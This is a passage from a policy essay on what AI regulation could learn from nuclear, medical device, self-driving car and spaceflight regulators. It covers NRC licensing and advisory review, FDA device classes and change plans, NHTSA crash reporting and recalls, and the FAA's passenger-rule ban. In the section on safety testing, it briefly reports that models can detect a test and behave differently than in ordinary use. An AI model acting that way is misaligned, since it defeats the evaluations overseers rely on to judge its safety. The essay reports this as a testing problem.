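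By 1973 the AEC itself was asking for regulation and promotion to be legally separated. President Richard Nixon also wanted a single agency for energy research, and the oil embargo that October made the matter urgent. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies began work on January 19, 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy. The NRC took over regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion and most of the laboratories, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress also gave the NRC a research office so that it would not have to rely entirely on the promoters for knowledge.

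An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would face a milder version of the AEC's conflict, because the department's main job is to promote American business.

### What the reactor safeguards committee does

The NRC inherited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which the AEC had formed in 1953 by merging two older committees. The committee is established in law partly because the AEC once overrode it. In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build an experimental breeder reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The committee reported that there was not yet enough evidence to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the report from the public.

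*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) includes this controversy in its history of the committee. According to the NRC, Congress made the committee permanent in 1957 and required a public hearing on each reactor case and publication of the committee's reports. The AEC could still reject the committee's advice but could no longer keep it secret. Fermi 1 partly melted down in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant, but nobody was hurt.

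The NRC appoints the committee's members, of whom there are at most 15, for four-year terms. By law the committee advises on the hazards of reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. When a company applies to build a reactor, the NRC's staff examine the company's safety analysis, ask questions and write their own evaluation. A subcommittee then goes through the difficult parts with the staff and the applicant. The full committee discusses the case, mostly in public, and writes to the commissioners to say whether it agrees with the staff. The commissioners make the decision.

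Unlike the FAA committee that drafted the drone rule, the safeguards committee consists of members who serve as individual experts and do not represent companies or associations. The commissioners therefore get a second technical opinion from people who will not gain from the licence. The committee does not provide neighbours' views on living beside a reactor, which the public hearing is partly meant to gather.

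The committee is now losing some of its freedom to choose its subjects. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues, as the NRC explains. In November 2026 the agency announced a direct final rule to carry this out. Such a rule skips the proposal stage and takes effect unless the agency receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supports the change in the announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

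There is a reasonable case for the rule, because the tenth copy of a familiar reactor needs less expert attention than the first of a new kind. A House bill from June 2026, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, goes further and would have the committee give advice only when the NRC specifically asked for it (Hill Heat, 2026). A regulator could then avoid unwelcome advice by not asking, and the AEC would have had strong reason to do that in 1956.

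### Part 53, a rule for new kinds of reactor

The NRC's main licensing rules date from 1956 and 1989 and were written with large water-cooled reactors in mind. Newer designs use coolants such as liquid sodium, helium or molten salt. Some of the old requirements make no sense for these reactors, so their developers have to ask for exemptions. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of January 2019, Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write rules that would suit any reactor technology. The result is Part 53 of the NRC's regulations.

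The NRC consulted unusually early and openly. From late 2020, years before the formal proposal, its staff released draft sections of the rule as they wrote them and discussed them in public meetings. Companies could object while the text was still easy to change, and everyone else could see what they were objecting to, whereas the FAA's drone committee kept its drafts private. Developers still complained that the NRC's draft was long and in places more demanding than the existing rules, and the commissioners ordered changes in March 2024. The NRC published its formal proposal that October.

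The commissioners approved the final rule on March 25, 2026. The rulemaking took nearly six years and included dozens of public meetings and several advisory committee reviews, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The drone rule has taken about as long. The NRC still finished more than a year before Congress's deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026), so a generous deadline may do little to hurry an agency.

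Part 53 took effect on April 29, 2026, and is optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The NRC's older rules often prescribe particular equipment. Part 53 instead sets the level of safety a reactor must reach and leaves the applicant to show how the design reaches it. Applicants rely heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways the reactor could fail, then estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do.

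Six years of consultation did not settle the NRC's rules, because the White House changed the agency's task before Part 53 was final. The White House's May 2025 order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and directed a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations (quoted in K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). By early July 2026, about two months after Part 53 took effect, the NRC had proposed another 553 pages of changes. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought the proposal might be the most consequential overhaul of reactor licensing in a generation.

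Another final rule, issued in October 2026, lets companies applying for a commercial licence rely on an earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. The NRC expects this to make its reviews more efficient. It is sensible not to repeat good tests, and the NRC still decides whether to grant the licence. However, the Energy Department also promotes nuclear power, so a promoter is again supplying some of the regulator's safety findings, although Congress separated the two roles in 1974.

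How much this matters depends on whether the NRC can disagree with the Energy and Defense departments. E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear* reports, citing three people who knew of the meeting, that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, told the NRC's chair and senior staff to expect to give "rubber stamp" approval to reactors those departments had tested. David Wright, the chair at the time, told senators that he would preserve the agency's independence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects more broadly to the 2025 orders, which, among other things, require the NRC to consult the two departments about radiation limits, although both have reasons to want reactors built quickly.

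### The dispute over a nuclear-style agency for AI

In June 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, argued for a federal AI agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Blake Scholl, who runs the supersonic aircraft company Boom, objected that the NRC had blocked all new nuclear power.

Khanna made the same comparison in an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, where he also cited the regulators of electricity and aviation. He wanted something stronger than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In September, Khanna (2026) gave more detail, calling for developers to get certification before releasing a model. The certification would cover containment, kill switches and human permission for an AI to rewrite itself, and releasing a model without certification would be a crime. Khanna's agency would therefore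 have the power from the start to stop a release, unlike the one Musk described in 2023. Some bills in Congress would also require approval before release.

Scholl's claim is too strong. The NRC licensed two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. During the 2010s it also licensed reactors at several sites, but the utilities chose not to build them, largely because gas was cheap. More recently, the NRC issued TerraPower a construction permit months ahead of schedule, as Whitehouse (2026) told a Senate committee in *Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse*. The permit was issued under the old rules and was the first commercial one in over 40 years for a reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

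A weaker objection, that requiring approval can delay useful technology, is harder to dismiss. Only two of the reactors whose construction the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, both at Vogtle. High interest rates, cost overruns and weak demand explain much of that, but changing safety requirements also made plants slower and more expensive to build. People blame a regulator for an accident but give it little credit for a plant that opens on time, so it has reason to be cautious. That caution also led to deaths, because coal plants, whose smoke kills people, supplied much of the electricity that reactors might have produced. An AI regulator with the same incentives might delay useful medical or scientific systems, and few people would notice the lost benefits.

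The NRC's recent history raises a different problem for Khanna, because a president can now direct such an agency. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, wants an AI commission at once, probably with five members. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favors independence in principle but thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional power to grant it. The president could promise not to dismiss members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, sees the same danger of White House control and prefers independent standards and audits to an agency.

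Sunstein also suggests that the commission might have to report on AI's risks within 90 days of its creation, which would give the insight stage a deadline.

### How the FDA sorted medical devices

Congress could require licences for reactors before a commercial industry existed. Medical devices were already in hospitals and in people's bodies when Congress decided to regulate them thoroughly, and in that respect they are more like AI models.

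The work began in 1969, when Nixon asked for a review of medical device regulation. A committee under Theodore Cooper, the head of the government's heart research institute, reported in September 1970 and recommended sorting devices into three classes by how much regulation each needed. The FDA then inventoried about 8,000 devices on the market and set up expert panels to classify them, without waiting for Congress. Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer at the time, described this work at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). The FDA technically had no authority for it, and its officials hoped that Congress would notice.

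Congress did, and Hutt spent two months rewriting the bill with two congressional staff members and a representative of the drug manufacturers. Tarver (2026) recalls in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* that concern about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, also spurred interest in a law. The Medical Device Amendments became law on May 28, 1976.

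| Class | Risk | Examples | Usual route to market today |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | Tongue depressors, elastic bandages | Mostly exempt from review |
| II | Middle | Powered bone drills, mercury thermometers | Clearance, by comparison with a device already on sale |
| III | Highest | Pacemakers, replacement heart valves | Full approval, usually with clinical data |

The panels reviewed the risks of each type of device and recommended a class for it. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) stresses that they did not judge whether any particular device was safe, and notes that the classification took until 1988. Manufacturers and consumers each have a representative on a panel, but only the physicians and scientists vote on what to recommend.

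As a second step, Congress planned for the FDA to issue a regulation for each type of high-risk device already on sale, requiring its manufacturers to apply for full approval. Until then, the old devices could stay on the market. New ones could join them through a lighter route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law, if they were "substantially equivalent" to a device from before 1976.

Congress set no deadline for the second step. By Hutt's account, the device law's drafters did not want another impossible deadline, so they trusted the FDA to set its own priorities. In 1958, Congress had given makers of existing food additives three years to get approval, and then had to pass two more laws to extend the time. In 1960, it allowed unlimited extensions for colour additives, and half a century later some still lacked approval. The 1962 drug law left the FDA with 8,000 old applications to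 review, and 20 products were still unresolved in 2010.

### What happened when full approval was delayed

The FDA had little money and a strong reason to prefer clearance, the lighter route, to full review. By 2005 a full review cost it about $870,000 on average, compared with $18,200 for a clearance. Officials made expensive work for themselves if they decided that a new device was not equivalent to an old one. From 1976 to 2009 they reached that decision for only 1 to 4 per cent of the notices they received each year.

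They also let companies chain comparisons, so small differences between successive devices could add up to a large one. A company could show that its device was equivalent to a recent one, which another company had compared with an earlier one, and so on back to a product from before 1976 whose safety the FDA had never reviewed.

In 1990 Congress lost patience and told the FDA to collect safety information on the remaining high-risk device types, decide by December 1995 which of them belonged in a lower class, and set a schedule for the rest. But Congress still set no deadline for finishing. In 1994 the FDA announced a strategy covering 117 types, 15 of which it considered an unreasonably high risk to public health.

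In January 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found the work unfinished. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) counted 228 submissions for high-risk devices that the FDA had cleared by the lighter route in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. They covered 24 types of device, including certain hip joints and automated defibrillators. Thirty-nine were for four types that the FDA had put in its most dangerous group in 1994. Two-thirds of the 228 were for devices that FDA databases flagged as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk. By October 2008 the FDA had moved four of the 24 types to a lower class, but manufacturers could still use the lighter route for the other 20. Officials said they would deal with these as resources and priorities allowed, but gave no date.

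Even on the lighter route, the FDA found 29 per cent of the high-risk submissions not equivalent, compared with 3 per cent of those in the two lower classes. GAO studied how the devices reached the market but did not measure how many patients they had harmed.

Metal-on-metal hip joints are the best-known case of harm. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold one that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to earlier joints. In some patients the metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and many patients needed a second operation. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. The FDA did not require full approval for this kind of joint until 2016. Full approval would probably have required clinical data before the hips went on sale, though it might not have revealed the problem, because some failures took years to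 appear.

At the start of its device programme, the FDA had over 170 high-risk types on the lighter route, according to its *515 Program Initiative*. In 2009 it still had to decide on 26 of them. Congress tried to help in 2012 by letting the agency decide by order instead of by rulemaking, although it still had to consult a panel, publish a proposal and consider comments. The FDA's *515 Project Status* lists the last decision in 2019, 43 years after the law. The FDA kept ten of the 26 types in the highest class, moved ten down and split the other six by use or technology. So companies had been selling 16 types of device for at least 35 years before the FDA decided that they needed full approval for some or all uses.

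An AI licensing law would have to deal with the same problem, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI models. If Congress exempted existing models and let developers clear new ones by comparison with them, each release might look like a modest change from the one before, yet a few releases could lead to a model with abilities nobody had reviewed. Congress could avoid this by setting a date after which the old models lose their exemption and giving the regulator enough staff to meet that deadline.

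### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has also had to work out how to approve software that keeps changing. It had authorised more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is poorly suited to AI software, which developers may want to retrain whenever they get better data.

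In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application to describe the changes it expects to make. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. In final guidance for AI devices, first issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a three-part plan that describes each planned change, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assesses the benefits and risks.

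Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and expects to retrain it on images from a new scanner. Its plan would state where the new images will come from and how the company will keep test images separate from training images. It would also set the minimum accuracy the new version must reach, including for particular groups of patients. If the retrained software passes, the company can release it and tell users what has changed. If it fails, the company must keep the old version or go back to the FDA. The plan would not let the company start using the software to look for tumours, because that is a different medical use.

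Such plans partly address the problem of speed that the drone rule showed, because the regulator reviews a method of updating once instead of reviewing every update. But the manufacturer must know in advance what it wants to change and how to test the result. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't know this, because training a larger model can produce abilities it did not plan. A plan could sensibly cover routine updates to such a model, with a new review whenever tests showed a marked rise in a dangerous ability.

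### The case for and against an "FDA for AI"

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use the term for a system in which a developer must run a minimum set of experiments and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results.

Requiring approval before use is attractive because it gives the regulator leverage. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA can stand up to large drug companies because it controls their access to the market, whereas the biggest technology companies can treat a fine as a minor expense. Drug companies also pay for costly trials because they can't sell a drug without them, so the FDA does not have to discover each drug's dangers at its own expense. An AI regulator that could withhold approval would probably learn faster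 than one that relied on voluntary reports.

Carpenter and Ezell warn that simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier models. The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a known substance at a known dose, but a developer can alter a model after release, and customers can retrain it or connect it to other software. Several companies may share the work, so it is not obvious which should seek approval. The AI Now Institute adds that if developing a system for internal use counts as being in the market, Walmart is an AI company. A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply, but the one the Biden administration chose in 2023 covered no model then in use, and computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular application is.

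The harms from AI are also harder to specify and contain. Drug regulators know roughly what kinds of injury to look for, while experts disagree about which harms advanced AI could cause, let alone how likely they are. A dangerous drug mostly injures the people who take it, but someone can use an AI model to attack people who have never used it. The FDA can recall a drug or have it stopped at the border, but those powers would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

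Even so, Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval outright. They think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties. That is an argument for learning first, but under a regulator that already has some rules to enforce. *Certified Safe* is more favourable to approval, though it too recommends several preparations before a regulator applies approval to frontier models. It proposes that the largest projects need permission both before training and before release. The NRC's traditional procedure similarly requires one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Permission to train would matter most if a model could do harm inside the company that made it, where a regulator that controlled only sales would have no authority.

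Stronger approval powers also give companies more reason to influence the regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees from applicants pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. That figure fits the drug programme better than the whole agency, where the share is nearer half. The concern about industry influence is still fair, because the FDA negotiates the fees and performance targets with the industry every five years. Officials may also hope for jobs with the companies they regulate. An AI regulator would probably also need to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose own AI products it would have to review.

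### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Drug trials have a narrow scope. Researchers randomly assign patients with a particular disease to the new drug or a comparison treatment, then compare outcomes they chose beforehand. If the patients resemble those who will later take the drug, the results give a fair estimate of how often it helps and harms. Trials still miss some risks. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

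Testers of a general-purpose AI model can't draw a similar sample, because nobody knows the full range of things people will ask it to do. Some users will also deliberately search for requests that defeat its safeguards, and average results on ordinary requests are a poor measure of that danger. Models can sometimes detect a test, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. A bad result is stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety, since other testers with more time or skill might have found a problem.

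Tests can still support a decision to refuse or delay a release, for example if a model gives a novice working instructions for a weapon. They can also support approval when the use is narrow. A hospital can compare the results of X-ray software with specialists' diagnoses, and the FDA already reviews such software. Approval based on trials is therefore more reliable for specialised AI than for frontier models, which supporters of approval most want to license.

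Reactor licensing suggests another standard. The applicant has to explain how the reactor could fail and what would prevent or contain each failure, and the NRC's staff and the safeguards committee look for mistakes in the argument. They rely on this analysis because full-sized reactors aren't repeatedly melted down to measure how often it happens. A regulator could ask AI developers for a similar case, and Khanna's proposal to certify containment would be a step toward that. Engineers can make a convincing case for a reactor because they understand the physics of its failures, but AI developers understand much less about why their models behave as they do. For now, an honest case would have to rely mainly on limits outside the model, such as restricted access, monitoring and the ability to shut it down.

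## Self-driving cars and private spaceflight: long learning periods

A company in the United States can put a self-driving car on the road without first showing a federal official that it drives well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, sets standards for brakes, lights and other equipment, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains that a self-driving car that meets those standards is legal, and that none of them sets a level of performance for the driving system. Some states, including California, do require permits.

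NHTSA has spent about ten years working out what a federal standard for self-driving cars should contain. The FAA has gone more than twenty years without general rules for the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, because Congress forbade it to write them. Musk runs a leading company in each field.

### From voluntary guidance to compulsory crash reports

NHTSA published its first policy on automated vehicles in 2016 and replaced it a year later with *A Vision for Safety*, which listed 12 safety topics and invited developers to publish an assessment of their own work on them, stressing that this was voluntary. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, which investigated the crash, recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and review them, but NHTSA kept them voluntary.

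In December 2020, the agency took a more formal step by issuing an advance notice, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). It asked how to define and measure the safety of a driving system, and suggested looking separately at how the system senses its surroundings, interprets them, plans a path and controls the car. The possible outcomes ranged from more guidance to binding performance standards, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA proposed framework for automated driving system safety* (2020). NHTSA thought it was too early to identify what a standard should cover, so it did not propose one, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *NHTSA Publishes Automated Driving ANPRM* (2020). NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety; Extension of Comment Period* (2021) extended the comment deadline to April 1, 2021, after a law firm asked for more time.

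Three months later, on June 29, 2021, NHTSA used a different power, its authority under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act to order "any person to file reports". It issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. Until then the agency had learned of such crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to tell it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

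The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a human to watch the road throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
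|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report for this alone |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

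The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to withhold some of the details an outside researcher would most want: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

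### What the crash reports can and cannot show

Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 assistance. These counts don't show which technology is safer, because millions of cars have Level 2 assistance while far fewer drive themselves, and companies must report minor crashes for self-driving cars that they need not report for Level 2 cars.

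The order does not require companies to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. One whose cars transmit data may learn of an airbag deployment almost at once, while another may depend on the owner to call and mention that driver assistance was on. The company with better monitoring can look more dangerous as a result. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers not to treat the data as representative of all crashes. A law that made AI developers report incidents, but not how much people use their models, would have the same problem.

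The reports are more useful as leads. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or other poor visibility. Each car had been using the driver assistance software that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they gave the agency good reason to ask how the software detects when its cameras can't see.

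Investigators also need complete reports. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The order gave NHTSA a clear legal basis for punishing the omission, which the voluntary guidance would not have done.

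In early 2025 some people expected the new administration to repeal the order, but it eased the order instead, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies had been required to report serious crashes within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The 2025 version gave them five days, added the $1,000 threshold, and dropped the monthly reports required even when companies had nothing to report. NHTSA said that the crashes it removed from the reporting requirement had seldom led to follow-up. The change was a sensible use of four years' experience, but it also means that totals from before and after June 2025 are not comparable.

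NHTSA says that from then until July 2026, its contact with reporting companies helped it open seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. The current order expires in April 2028, and the agency is drafting a rule to make the reporting duty permanent.

### Recalls without a driving standard

NHTSA can act against defective driving software without a rule about driving. The Safety Act requires manufacturers to meet every standard that applies to their vehicles and, separately, to recall any vehicle with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not a standard covers the faulty part. The crash-reporting order treats a driving system, including its software, as motor vehicle equipment, so the recall duty applies to it.

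Investigators in NHTSA's defects office usually begin by demanding data from the company, and most companies agree to a recall before the agency orders one. If a company refuses, NHTSA makes an initial decision, lets the company answer at a public meeting, and can then issue an order. The company can fight the order in court, where the government has to prove the defect. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government could do so by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying their engineering cause. That standard makes it easier to prove defects in software based on neural networks, since even its developers may be unable to say why it made a particular mistake.

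In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. No federal vehicle standard covers how a car should behave in either situation, but state traffic laws do. The Transportation Department now says that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may be evidence of a safety defect (Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

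Congress wrote the recall duty in 1966, knowing nothing about driving software. A general duty not to sell products with unreasonable dangers can cover hazards that legislators did not foresee, which is encouraging for anyone drafting an AI statute before the insight stage. But courts would still decide what counts as a defect, and the duty works slowly. NHTSA normally needs a pattern of failures before it can act, and the cars usually stay on the road while it investigates. California, which required approval before use, acted faster after the San Francisco crash. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 22 days, and Cruise recalled its 950 cars two weeks after that.

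### The failed review programme and the rules of 2026

In January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, NHTSA proposed a voluntary review programme called AV STEP. The proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), offered companies possible exemptions from equipment standards in return for more reporting and public disclosure. Companies could enter at one of two levels, depending on whether their cars needed a person ready to take over, according to Varnum's *NHTSA Proposes National Voluntary Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Oversight* (2025). An independent assessor would examine their safety work.

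NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that NHTSA had wanted the programme to cover a large share of automated driving, but industry comments suggested that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory. Both comments relate to the same weakness, which is that NHTSA had little to offer companies in exchange for their data because they could already run most self-driving cars legally. The crash-reporting order, which is compulsory, is still in force.

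Under a framework announced in April 2025, NHTSA has concentrated on removing equipment requirements that make sense only for human drivers. During 2026 it proposed no longer requiring a gear display, windscreen wipers or a brake pedal in vehicles without manual controls, though these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance. In October it proposed rules covering equipment, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only a computer can drive. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) suggests that these rules suit Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, suspiciously well, although Amazon's Zoox also runs vehicles without steering wheels.

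Until such rules are final, a company that wants to deploy a car without a pedal needs an exemption. NHTSA granted the first one for commercial robotaxis in 2026. It now attaches operating conditions to exemptions and can change them as the software develops, so a service might start slowly in one district and expand later. This is a promising way to regulate a product that keeps changing. But the missing pedal triggers the review, so a company can put the same software in a car with pedals and a steering wheel without asking NHTSA.

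Work on the driving itself has moved much more slowly. In March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would develop performance requirements. The Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned rules scheduled an advance notice for October 2026 and stated that there was still no uniform way to assess how safely these vehicles drive. In September NHTSA was still preparing the notice, according to Fischer. The agency's next formal step was to be another advance notice, almost six years after its first on the subject. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg that he hoped to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

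Part of the difficulty is legal. A federal vehicle standard must be practicable and objective, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its car passes. Objective tests work well for stopping distance but are harder to write for judgement in traffic, and a developer could train its software to pass a fixed set of them. The United Nations regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026 with American support, relies partly on requirements that the manufacturer present a reasoned safety case, show that it manages safety properly and monitor its vehicles after release. By voting for the regulation, the United States agreed to consider adopting it, but a safety case that officials must judge on its merits fits poorly with a law that demands objective tests.

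### Congress's ban on spaceflight passenger rules

In October 2004 SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane, won a $10 million prize for reaching space twice within two weeks. Two months later Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, which barred the FAA for eight years from regulating a spacecraft's design or operation to protect the people aboard. Supporters called this a learning period. The FAA kept its power to license launches and protect people on the ground. Operators must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and that the government has not certified it as safe. Passengers must also consent in writing.

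The ban was due to end in December 2012. Congress extended it to October 2015, then by six months, then to October 2023. After several short extensions, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 set the current expiry date of January 1, 2028. By then the ban will have lasted 23 years, almost three times as long as Congress first planned.

The law makes an exception for specific dangers. The FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice, but only after it has killed or seriously injured someone during a licensed or permitted human spaceflight, or contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of death or serious injury.

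SpaceShipTwo broke up over California on October 31, 2014, during a test flight under an FAA permit. The co-pilot died and the pilot was seriously injured. The NTSB found that the co-pilot had unlocked the movable tail too early, and that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the vehicle against a single human error of that kind. The accident allowed the FAA to use the exception to the learning period and require such protection, but it made no rule. The spacecraft's owner, Virgin Galactic, added a device to prevent early unlocking, so a rule might have achieved little for that vehicle, but it could have made clear to other designers that the FAA would not accept the same weakness.

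The exception also seems to leave out failures on flights without people. In September 2022 a Blue Origin New Shepard rocket failed while carrying only experiments, though its capsule escaped safely. The company had flown six people on the same type of rocket a month earlier. The FAA required 21 corrective actions before New Shepard flew again, but it did so under its accident and licensing powers.

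During the ban, the FAA may publish advice and discuss future rules with companies. It issued recommended practices for protecting occupants in 2014 and revised them in 2023. In 2023 it also chartered a rulemaking committee, like the one that worked on the drone rule, to recommend how it might regulate occupant safety once the ban ends. If an occupant safety rule takes as long as the drone rule has, the FAA might not finish it until well after 2030.

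Companies that favour extending the ban argue that there have been too few flights to support good rules. The vehicles also differ greatly. Some drop from a carrier aircraft, some ride a rocket to the edge of space and back, and some orbit for days. A requirement based on one design could rule out a safer one. Industry witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in October 2023 that the FAA was already struggling to process launch licences, and asked for more time. They could also argue that passengers choose the risk and accept it in writing.

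James Oberstar, a Democratic congressman who opposed the 2004 law, objected that it would make officials wait for deaths. Musk later made almost the same complaint about regulation in general, although his company SpaceX flies private passengers under the ban. A 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, recommended letting the ban expire that October. Its case is persuasive because ending the ban would not impose any rule. The FAA would still have to put any rule through notice and comment, and it could write different requirements for different vehicles. Consent is also a weak safeguard when passengers can't inspect the engineering and the vehicle has a short safety record.

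### What evidence would have ended the learning

The two cases still differ on consent, since a space passenger has at least read a warning, while Elaine Herzberg never agreed to take part in Uber's test. For that reason alone, one might expect regulators to be stricter with cars, and they have been. NHTSA compels companies to report, can demand recalls and may write a driving standard whenever it is ready. The FAA can study and advise, but it generally cannot require a particular safeguard on every passenger spacecraft until 2028, even if it becomes convinced that one is needed.

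NHTSA is free to write a rule but has not written one. In 2020 it decided that a standard would be premature, but did not say what it would need to learn first. Some of the relevant arithmetic had been available since 2016, when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would need to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. If fatal accidents happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, e^(−*rn*) falls to 0.05 after about 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as those drivers.

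Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. A fleet with the average human driver's death rate would have about a one-in-four chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, so deaths are a poor early test of safety. Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common, so NHTSA could have set a target for them and expected to learn years sooner whether the cars met it. It would have needed mileage figures from every company, which its crash-reporting order doesn't require.

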